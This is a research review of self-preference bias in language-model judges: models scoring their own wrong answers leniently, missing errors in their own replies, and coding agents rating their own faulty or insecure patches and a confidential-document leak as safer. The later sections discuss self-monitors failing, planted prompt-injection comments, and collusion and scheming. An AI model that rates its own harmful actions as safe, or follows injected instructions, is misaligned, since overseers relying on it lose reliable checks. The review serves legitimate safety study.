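| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 9.4 | 52.8 → 10.3 | 45.0 → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 → −2.8 | 60.0 → 12.9 | 25.8 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 → 12.4 | 67.6 → 17.1 | 15.3 → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → 20.0 | 62.0 → 19.3 | 25.8 → 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 → −5.1 | 18.7 → −12.6 | 28.0 → −0.3 |
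| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 → −4.7 | 35.5 → 0.3 | 29.6 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 → −2.1 | 46.8 → 7.3 | 37.8 → 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → 23.3 | 38.7 → 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 → −1.6 | 33.9 → −5.9 | 22.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 → 1.4 | 43.2 → 0.9 | 41.0 → 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B is close to the pure guesser. On all three tasks, it gave its own wrong answers about half the vote and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same share. In mathematics, seven of the 11 judges scored below zero, meaning they were harder on their own wrong answers than on other models'. Llama-3.2-3B scored below zero on every task.

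More of the effect remains in the larger Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-72B, about 20 points remained in mathematics and factual questions and 10 in code, though the mathematics result comes from only 20 wrong answers. On open-ended requests, nothing remained for the Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters, while 9 points remained for the 14-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Size does not explain all of the variation, because Llama-3.3-70B had the highest excess in the table on factual questions and a negative one in mathematics, and Gemma-2-9B still had an excess of 23 points on open-ended requests.

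Across all four experiments, 28 of 54 results stayed significantly above zero and 21 were at zero or below.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract can be read as saying that the results which survived the control make up 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which is close to the opposite. The results show that the introduction is correct, since the control removes 89.6% on average and leaves 10.4%. This figure is the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 results, excluding those for news summaries.

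The 90% average includes reductions above 100%, which occur where the excess went negative. Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions, for example, counts as a 167% reduction and helps to offset judges whose bias remained. Capping these cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control removed only 60% to 69% of the excess, depending on the task. The claim that 90% of self-preference is poor judgement is therefore fair for the average experiment in this set but inaccurate for its strongest judges.

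The most surprising result came from the news summaries, where GPT-5 decided which of two summaries was better. When GPT-4's summary was the worse one, GPT-4 still gave it a probability of 47% to 49%, but it gave other models' losing summaries 67% to 70%. This suggests that GPT-4's original preference for its own summaries was not because they were its own, but it does not rule that out. The control ensures only that GPT-4's summary and its stand-in lost to the same opponent. The stand-ins came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and another model of 405 billion parameters, all newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

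Roytburg and colleagues tried to meet this objection for the questions with known answers. In one check, they used only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the working differed. Averaged over the three tasks, the excess stayed at about 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 13 to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama-3.3-70B. Believing the wrong answer therefore does not fully explain the excess. The judges also found their own working more convincing than a stand-in's working towards the same answer, which is a problem for using a model to audit its own reasoning.

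The control also complicates the advice to let a judge reason first. Roytburg and colleagues tested five judges with and without reasoning and call the benefit inconsistent. Their results for factual questions and code are more favourable than that. The excess was lower with reasoning for all five judges on factual questions and for four on code. In mathematics it was higher for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it rose from −3 points to 18. The runs with reasoning included many more wrong answers than those without, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

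### One requirement at a time

Side-by-side comparison may encourage favouritism, because the judge has to choose one answer over another. Many developers now use checklists instead, where the judge marks whether a single answer meets a single requirement. An objective requirement should leave little room for the judge's taste.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on requirements that a program could check. Some were instructions about form, such as using no commas. Others were tests for 177 programming problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test. Using only cases where the requirement was not met, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge treated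 both equally.

On the programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failing programs (38%), but only 1.9% of other models' failing programs, a ratio of 20. The rates were 20% for its own and 3% for others' with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, and 30% and 17% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference, at 6% and 8%. Gemma-3-12B showed none either, but it was nearly useless as a judge because it passed about 60% of all failing programs, whichever model had written them.

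The ratio of 20 is high partly because GPT-5 rarely made errors about other models' code. The 36-point gap is a better measure of the effect's size, and it is still by far the largest in the group.

GPT-5 passed about 94% of the tests as a programmer, so its failures could be unusually subtle. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest, where it judged none of its own failures to be passes. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then about 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 against Qwen3-235B, with wide margins of error. Difficulty seems to explain much of the twentyfold figure, but not all of it.

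The rest is not necessarily favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the code, like the model with the wrong discount rule.

The bias was much smaller on the instructions about form, which leave less to misunderstand. Only two of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. More reasoning did not reduce the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with reasoning, even as its overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The margins of error are wide, and a ratio can rise in this way when a judge's mistakes about other models' work fall faster than its mistakes about its own. The open-weight judges that also compared answers side by side on this task favoured themselves considerably more in that format, so checklists seem to help.

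In a set of medical conversations, where the requirements were matters of opinion, GPT-5 scored itself four to five points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own failures than with other models'. These figures are less reliable than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five models.

### Do more capable models judge more fairly?

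If self-preference were mostly poor judgement, better models should have less of it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. These requests have no correct answer, so the team had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every reply out of ten, and treated two replies as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Human experts agreed with these classifications about 80% of the time on cases chosen to be close.

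Each model then compared its own replies with equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. As a baseline, the team took pairs of equally good replies by two other models, designated one of them in advance, and recorded how often the judge chose that one. The bias is the difference:

β = (rate of choosing its own reply) − (rate of choosing the designated reply)

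Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no preference either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own replies 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

Yang and colleagues found that models that wrote better replies, or were better at telling good replies from bad, were often just as biased as weaker models and sometimes more so. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly neutral, while its successor V3.2 had the second-largest preference for its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models in the set, had the largest bias against its own replies, so capability does not predict the direction of the bias very well. A bias score near zero does not always indicate fairness either. Llama-3.2-3B scored near zero because its choice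 almost always changed with the order of the replies.

The baseline corrects for the effect of order but not for general tastes in style, though Yang and colleagues intend it to correct for both. Either reply in a pair written by other models may be the designated one, so a perfectly consistent judge would score about 50% on the baseline whatever its tastes. The baseline therefore does not correct for a judge that likes, for example, brisk replies with many headings and also writes them. LongCat's 31 points could reflect a preference for its own style, which it would extend to any good imitation. Claude's negative score could likewise reflect different standards from those of GPT-5 and Gemini, rather than a bias against its own replies.

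*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give the same answer, so it doesn't have to assume that two different answers are equally good. Having every judge rank the same text is the tidiest way to remove quality from the measurement, although it too doesn't separate a model's taste from self-preference.

### The part that remains

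After the controls, small models show little or no self-preference, but some larger ones still score their own wrong answers 10 to 20 points higher than wrong answers from other sources. This matters more for audits than for rankings. If a model is wrong on one question in twenty, an excess of 20 points on those questions raises its average score by one point, which would rarely change a ranking. But an audit is meant to catch wrong answers, and the same excess would let an extra one in five through.

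Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity with the text did not fully explain the bias. They repeated their analysis of the programming tests for nine open-weight judges, using only the quarter of programs that each judge could best predict, as measured by perplexity. The ratio was still 1.5, though it could plausibly be as low as 1.1. They also asked the judges which programs they had written. Among the programs that a judge had in fact written, the ratio was 1.9 for those it said it had written and 0.7 for those it said it had not. This is consistent with recognition driving the bias, but also with a simpler explanation, that judges both claim and pass programs that look right to them.

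*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* had judges score selections that models had made rather than text they had written, so there was no writing style to like or recognise. When the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias in the opposite direction remained after the team adjusted for quality and each judge's severity. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

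Removing the names from a transcript would therefore prevent the bias that labels add, but not any bias caused by the text itself.

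## The same mistake in the model's own answer and in someone else's

In 2023 and 2024, researchers often found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again without learning whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to find a mistake but could correct it when told where it was. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that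 prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. This work concerned models that are now several generations old, so it is mostly of historical interest.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues also could not show whether models judged their own answers leniently. GPT-4's accuracy fell because it abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones, and abandoning a right answer is the opposite of leniency. When a model missed a mistake in its own answer, it might have missed the same mistake in someone else's. Separating inability from leniency requires showing the model an identical mistake from another source, which they did not do.

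### One error in two positions

Tsui (2025) made that comparison in *Self-Correction Bench* with 14 open models that either had no training in long reasoning or had their reasoning mode switched off. In one version of each problem, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui prefills the model's reply with the same wrong answer and lets the model continue. For example, the prefilled reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" is "The answer is 3." One model stopped there, but when the same words came from the user, it explained that the answer was 2.

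The problems came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest set had 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second had 1,313 school word problems, each with a worked solution to which GPT-4.1 had added one mistake. The third had 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that a language model had really produced. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether each final answer was right.

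Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (share put right in the model's own reply) / (share put right in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 problems when the error is in the user's message, and on 20 of the same 100 when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that reached only 8 and 2 right answers would also score 75%, so the measure doesn't show how many errors a model fails to correct. A score of zero means the error's location made no difference, and a negative score means the model did better with errors in its own reply.

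The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the average percentage of right answers across the 14 models. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

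The models varied widely around these averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning off corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, corrected nearly all the trivial errors when they came from the user, but 43% when they were in its own reply. So the model could have corrected many of the errors it left in its own reply.

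Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so prompting a model to reconsider can only help. Huang and colleagues had found that reviewing also leads models to change right answers to wrong ones, which this benchmark can't measure.

The gap also doesn't depend only on whose mistake it is. The model wrote neither version of the error, and one counts as its own only because it appears in the model's reply. That placement also changes the task, because after a user's message the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, while after an error in its own reply it has to continue from text that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

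Evidence from the activations of two small models suggests that the role itself matters. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each problem, then subtracted this average while the model processed an error in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of school problems corrected from 1.9% to as much as 31%, while changing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that some models carry an internal mark for text in the assistant's turn. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

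### Errors that the models really made

The 64.5% comes from planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in practice. For a more natural test, Tsui took mistakes that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the problem set.

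Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. I read it more cautiously, because a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds by luck, whichever role the first attempt appears in. The models still left around nine in ten of these mistakes uncorrected when they were moved to the user's message. For small models on problems they find hard, inability or a shared misunderstanding seems to account for far more missed errors than leniency does. A larger model knows more and might correct a larger share.

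### Why models skip over their own errors

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. People write polished answers and prefer to read them. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in collections of training examples. In five standard collections the median example had none. In two collections that reasoning models had generated, the medians were 30 and 170.

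To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples from one of those two collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the school problems, it corrected 36% of the errors in its own reply, up from 2%, although more than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics. However, part of the 76% reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets, which also narrows the gap.

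Models trained to reason at length mostly had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised the rate to 79.3%. Such training did not always close the gap. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 46% of the trivial errors in its own reply, compared with 14% for the ordinary version, but it corrected 91% of those from the user. Still, most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how they behave.

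### When the error is in the chain of thought

The errors in Tsui's test were in answers and worked solutions. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a block marked as the model's own thinking. They kept only the tasks where the model then went two turns without correcting the claim, and asked it to audit its reasoning so far. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word outside the thinking, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. This is closer to an audit than Tsui's test because the model is explicitly asked to look for errors.

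Llama-3.3-70B never identified the wrong claim in mathematics when it appeared only in the model's own thinking, but identified it 87% of the time when it also appeared in the memory block. GPT-4o's identification rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim appeared in a user's message, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 53% to 93%. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of the positions outside the model's thinking produced a significant gain, although each combination had only 30 tasks.

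Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the team tested how much this mattered by giving Qwen2.5-72B a second copy inside its own thinking. That raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 53 for a copy in the memory block. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a meaningless tag added 17 to 23 points. So the outside role seems to account for a good part of the gain, but making the claim stand out also helps. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

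The measure counts only explicit corrections, where the model names the claim and rejects it. When the claim appeared in their own thinking, models often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. When the team scored only the final answers, where the claim appeared made no significant difference. The leniency may therefore matter little to someone who just wants the answer, but someone using the audit to find faulty steps would miss the errors that the model corrected silently.

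This distinction may also explain a more encouraging result. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the chains of thought of several open models and found robust self-correction, even in models not trained for long reasoning. Some corrections were subtle and implicit, while others openly acknowledged the error.

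Reasoning models again did better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B identified 77% of the wrong claims in its own thinking, so it had little room to improve. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 identified all the wrong claims in every position. Relabelling a single claim also has limited practical use, because someone must already know which claim is wrong.

### Accepting a correction

Besides missing its own errors, a model could resist correction when someone else points them out. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. It found no detectable difference between a draft's author and a fresh reader. The errors were in drafts the models had actually written, unlike the planted errors above.

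For each of 85 faulty drafts, the researchers found one small edit that fixed a violated instruction without violating another. Neither the author model nor the fresh reader, which came from a different model family, was told that a program had approved the edit. Authors rejected 15.3% of these edits and fresh readers rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7).

Taken at face value, the interval makes a large defensive effect unlikely, since its upper end has authors rejecting only about 3 points more than fresh readers. A sizeable effect in the other direction remains possible, with authors rejecting up to 13 points less. But the comparison does not separate the effect of authorship from each model's general strictness. Authors in all four families rejected between 14% and 18%, while their fresh readers rejected between 9% and 44%. Strict readers could therefore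 hide some real reluctance among authors. For GPT-4o mini, which wrote 34 of the drafts and had the least strict readers, the gap was +4.9 points and could plausibly have been as high as +14.7. Using a fresh copy of the author as the reader would have kept strictness constant.

The author models' reasons for rejecting edits show little sign of defensiveness, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 38 of 39 rejections, the model objected to the edit itself, for instance because it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other, the model just preferred the original. The test used mid-tier models, because stronger ones make too few mistakes on IFEval, and it covered simple instructions rather than style or argument, where there is more room for taste.

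This null result is compatible with Tsui's finding. In *Self-Correction Bench*, nobody tells the model that anything is wrong, and it has to interrupt its own reply to point out the error. In the IFEval test, the model only has to judge a proposed edit, which shows it where to look. Tyen and colleagues found that models that cannot locate a mistake may still handle it well once someone else has located it. A model could therefore audit its own transcript poorly and still respond fairly to another auditor's findings.

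Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested an intermediate case, in which the model is asked to review but has to find the errors itself. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6. The model found 28.3% of the errors when it reviewed in the same session, with the full history, and 27.1% in a fresh session, where it also reported somewhat fewer false findings. On a score that combines errors found and false findings, the fresh session's small lead over the same-session review was not significant, but it scored significantly higher than a second review in the same session.

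That is weak support for the common advice to review in a fresh context, and it depends on Song's decision to leave out one of the three same-session runs because its records could not be verified as the model's real output. With that run included, the fresh session would have had a significant lead over a single review too.

### How one audit affects the next

When a model reviews several pieces of work in one conversation, the earlier reviews stay in its context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models audit a worked mathematics solution and repair any errors, then audit a second, unrelated solution. People had verified every step of the second solution, so any error the model reported was a false alarm. For comparison, the same models audited the same solutions after an equally long exchange about something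 else.

The experiment used three open models and five wordings of the request. The earlier audit and repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. In many of the earlier audits, though, the model had found nothing wrong. When the first solution was faulty, false alarms fell by 3.3, 7.3 and 12.1 points in the three models, compared with having no earlier exchange. Finding an error made a clear extra difference only in Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. One of the two Qwen models still declared the faulty solution correct at the end of most of its supposed repairs, so the test could not show much for that model.

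Fewer false alarms could mean a sharper auditor or just a more lenient one. To find out, the team also gave the models solutions with known errors. Let H be the share of faulty solutions that a model flags and F the share of sound ones, and let z convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Signal-detection theory then gives two measures:

sharpness d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

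With one wording, the earlier audit lowered Ministral's hit rate (H) from 96.9% to 95.7% and its false-alarm rate (F) from 69.1% to 62.6%. By these formulas, its sharpness (d′) barely changed, from about 1.37 to 1.40, while its threshold (c) rose from −1.18 to −1.02, so the model needed more evidence before reporting an error. The threshold rose in all 15 combinations, and none showed a clear gain in sharpness.

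Leniency helped here because Ministral had been flagging more than two thirds of the sound solutions. One researcher checked 50 of these false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be simply wrong. With reasoning on, the two Qwen models raised far fewer false alarms to begin with. The earlier audit still removed nearly a fifth of them, but overall accuracy no longer improved.

This leniency has little to do with whether the work is the model's own. The second solution came from elsewhere, and in the Qwen models, putting the model's own name or another's on the earlier audit made almost no difference, nor did placing it in the assistant's turn or the user's. The effect also isn't universal. The researchers had excluded two of Google's Gemma models because their verdicts hardly changed with the framing, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after an earlier audit.

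Comparing how a model treats its own work and others' can be misleading if the model audits its own work after a round of repairs and others' work in a new conversation. The model may look biased towards itself even if only the order of the tasks has changed its threshold for reporting a mistake.

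## Coding agents that rate their own patches and actions

Khullar and three colleagues tested whether a model would rate the same work differently depending on whether it appeared in the user's turn or the assistant's. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic and two are at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The models rated software patches and agents' actions, such as forwarding an email, without seeing the chain of thought behind them.

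### The design

The experiments varied who produced the action and where it stood when the judge rated it.

| Who produced the action | Same reply | Later turn | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge (on-policy) | The judge writes the action and the rating in one reply | The action stands as the assistant's message, and the user then asks for a rating | The action arrives in a user's message in a new conversation |
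| Another model or a person (off-policy) | The action stands at the start of the judge's reply | The action stands as the assistant's message, and the user then asks for a rating | The action arrives in a user's message in a new conversation |

Self-attribution bias is a change for the better as the action moves left along a row. For a single patch i,

shift(i) = rating of i as the judge's own work − rating of i in a fresh context

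Both ratings concern the same text, so its quality, length and style affect both and cancel out. Experiments on self-preference had to compare two different texts and argue that they were equally good. Style could still matter if a judge recognises its own style and responds to it only when the text is in the assistant's turn.

The comparison is cleanest when the rating comes in a later turn, because the same saved patch goes into both conversations. The paper is less clear about ratings given in the same reply as the patch. According to its method section, the judge writes the patch and the rating together, but according to its list of limitations, the patch comes from a run in which no rating was requested. The paper also reports some same-reply results for other authors' work, despite stating that it would omit them.

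### Patches, emails and phishing links

For the main test of correctness, the models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The team chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote its patch in a single attempt. A patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's own tests, and the judges rated its correctness out of ten.

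For the security test, the team planted code comments disguised as maintainers' notes that encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way that lets attackers insert commands. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads while working. The team kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment. Judges then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it.

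Two further tests concerned agents that use a computer. One had 200 written scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails and the rest fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate notifications. The other used a simulated company in which an AI assistant handles email, learns that it may be replaced and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The judges rated how risky each action was.

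The paper reports ten models but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results do not cover any current model.

### Higher ratings for failing patches

In a fresh context, the judge separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the judge rated its own patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. For every 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge ranked about 1 pair wrongly in a fresh context, 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same reply.

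The AUROC fell because the scores of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. This may be partly because a working patch that already scores nine has little room to rise, but the judge still became worse at telling the two apart. If all the scores had risen equally, its ranking of the patches would have been as good as before.

Suppose an agent writes five sound patches and five faulty ones, and merges every patch it rates at or above a cut-off. The ratings below are invented.

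| Ratings | Sound patches | Faulty patches | AUROC | Lowest cut-off that stops every faulty patch | Sound patches merged at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Two points added to every patch | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Two points added to faulty patches only | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.90 | 8 | 2 of 5 |

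If the developer keeps the cut-off at 6, a two-point bonus lets two faulty patches through, whether it goes to every patch or only to the faulty ones. If every patch got the bonus, the developer can fix this by raising the cut-off to 8. If only the faulty patches got it, a cut-off of 8 also blocks three of the five sound patches. No cut-off can separate the two groups any longer, because some faulty patches now score as high as sound ones.

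### Unsafe approvals and leaked documents

Judges were also more willing to approve patches with planted security flaws when the conversation implied that they had written the patches themselves. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve them.

Some of that increase may have come from the planted comments. A model that has just followed a comment recommending an unsafe practice still has the comment in its context and may treat it as permission. If the judge in the fresh context saw the patch without the comment, the two judges had different information. A reader of Khullar and colleagues' summary on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, raised this objection more generally, wondering how much of the effect came from the text appearing in the context twice and how much from the steps that led up to it.

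In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. If a system uses the rating to decide whether an action goes ahead, a single reversal can allow the leak, even if the average rating has hardly changed.

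The team left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or substituted a safer one. A model that denies taking an action is probably not rating it leniently, so leaving these cases out may make the models look more lenient than they were overall. The average effect could also be fairly modest. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 version of the study, models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

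Khullar and colleagues compare their result to collusion, in which one copy of a model would deliberately cover for another. Researchers usually discuss collusion in connection with scheming, where a model pursues hidden goals and deceives its overseers. The team thinks scheming is a very unlikely cause here, so a monitor can apparently approve its own bad actions without scheming. Such approval does similar damage whatever the cause, so a developer who has ruled out scheming still can't assume that a self-monitor is safe.

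### Stating who wrote the work

Telling a judge that it had written a patch made little difference to its risk ratings. The team presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context, labeled as the judge's own, as another model's, or with no author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the model had written the patch earlier in the conversation, its ratings fell well below that range.

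In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found a similarly small effect in a much larger set of models. They asked 40 model versions to rate the reliability of proposed answers on a seven-point scale, and changed only the line that named the author. Answers labelled as the judge's own scored 0.105 points higher than the same answers labelled as another model's (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). The label made no difference to corrections in a matched test, where all 34 versions tested corrected every wrong answer under both labels, but a test that every model passes can't detect a small difference.

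A pilot for *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* also found almost no effect. Two models accepted 44.3% of good corrections when told that the draft was theirs, and 43.5% when told that another model had written it. The pilot used only 11 drafts, so the margin of error was nearly ten percentage points.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found a larger effect. Its ten judges scored selections of story ideas for qualities such as originality and coherence. The average score was about 4.9 out of 7 under the label "your own selection" and 4.5 under "another language model", and all ten judges scored higher under the "own" label. Story ideas have no correct answer, so a judge may rely more on the label than it would with code that either works or doesn't.

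The results for code and stories are closer than they first appear, because a difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship very weak because the effect of implied authorship was much larger.

A possible reason is that the words "you wrote this" leave the patch in the user's turn. Li and colleagues found that some models internally mark text in the assistant's turn, and telling a model that it wrote the text might not produce the same mark. In that case, deleting the model's name from a transcript would help little if the work still appeared as the assistant's message.

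### Why stored examples overrate a self-monitor

Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate each other's patches. Ratings were inflated mainly when a model judged its own patch. The inflation was much weaker, and often disappeared, when another model's patch was put in the same position. This suggests that the prompt did not simply make the models more generous overall, since that should have raised the ratings of other models' patches too.

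Developers may miss the bias because they often test a monitor on stored examples by other models or people. The judge's AUROC on stored patches was 0.99 in both the same-reply and later-turn formats. When it rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.89 in the same-reply format and 0.92 in the later-turn format. Testing on stored examples would also mislead a developer about where to set the cut-off. In the invented example, if the stored patches receive the ratings in the first row and the agent's own patches receive those in the last, a cut-off of 6 stops every faulty patch in the test but lets through two in five once the agent is deployed.

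Part of the AUROC gap, however, could come from a difference between the two judges. According to the figure's caption, both rated GPT-5's patches, but the judge was GPT-5 in the on-policy case and Claude Sonnet 4 in the off-policy case. The full comparison, in which every model rated every other, is better evidence that stored examples hide the bias.

In a fresh context, the same comparison showed little leniency towards a judge's own patches. But those ratings average over working and failing patches, so they could hide leniency towards the failing ones. Pombal and colleagues counted only failing programs and found that GPT-5 passed its own far more often than it passed other models'. A fresh context may therefore not make GPT-5 a fair judge of its own failures.

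A judge can be lenient toward actions it did not produce. Ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, where none of the judges had generated the actions. The results for essays on moral dilemmas, which the judges had not written either, are hard to interpret. The main text reports that models more often shifted in their own favour, but an appendix table, as labelled, shows seven of ten models judging more harshly when an essay appeared to be theirs. The two would agree if the table's signs were reversed.

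G. and Lindsey found a similar pattern in how models process text. Llama-3.1-70B had lower entropy on its own replies, and this effect was most pronounced when the replies appeared in the assistant's turn.

G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3-32B, an open model, through its training. After the first stage, which taught it to imitate example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only in the assistant's turn. Training on which of two answers is better then extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning widened it. Training like this could explain why both authorship and position matter. But G. and Lindsey measured entropy, not ratings, so the connection with leniency is still a guess.

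### More reasoning

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use when it rated the risk of patches, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though it did in some cases. They suggest that the bias may have weakened in those cases because the reasoning behind the action is missing when the model rates it, so the conversation looks less like the model's own.

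This result comes from one model in one setting, and in Tsui's test, reasoning did help Qwen3-32B correct planted errors in its own reply. The task may explain the difference. A model can find an arithmetic error by working through the problem again, while a risk rating depends on how seriously the model takes a danger it may already have noticed.

### Short tasks and staged misconduct

In these tests, a judge typically rated a single action soon after it happened. Real agents can work for hours, and their software often replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The team did not test how the bias develops over many turns or whether it survives summarising. A summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's original words, or preserve it by presenting the work as finished and sound.

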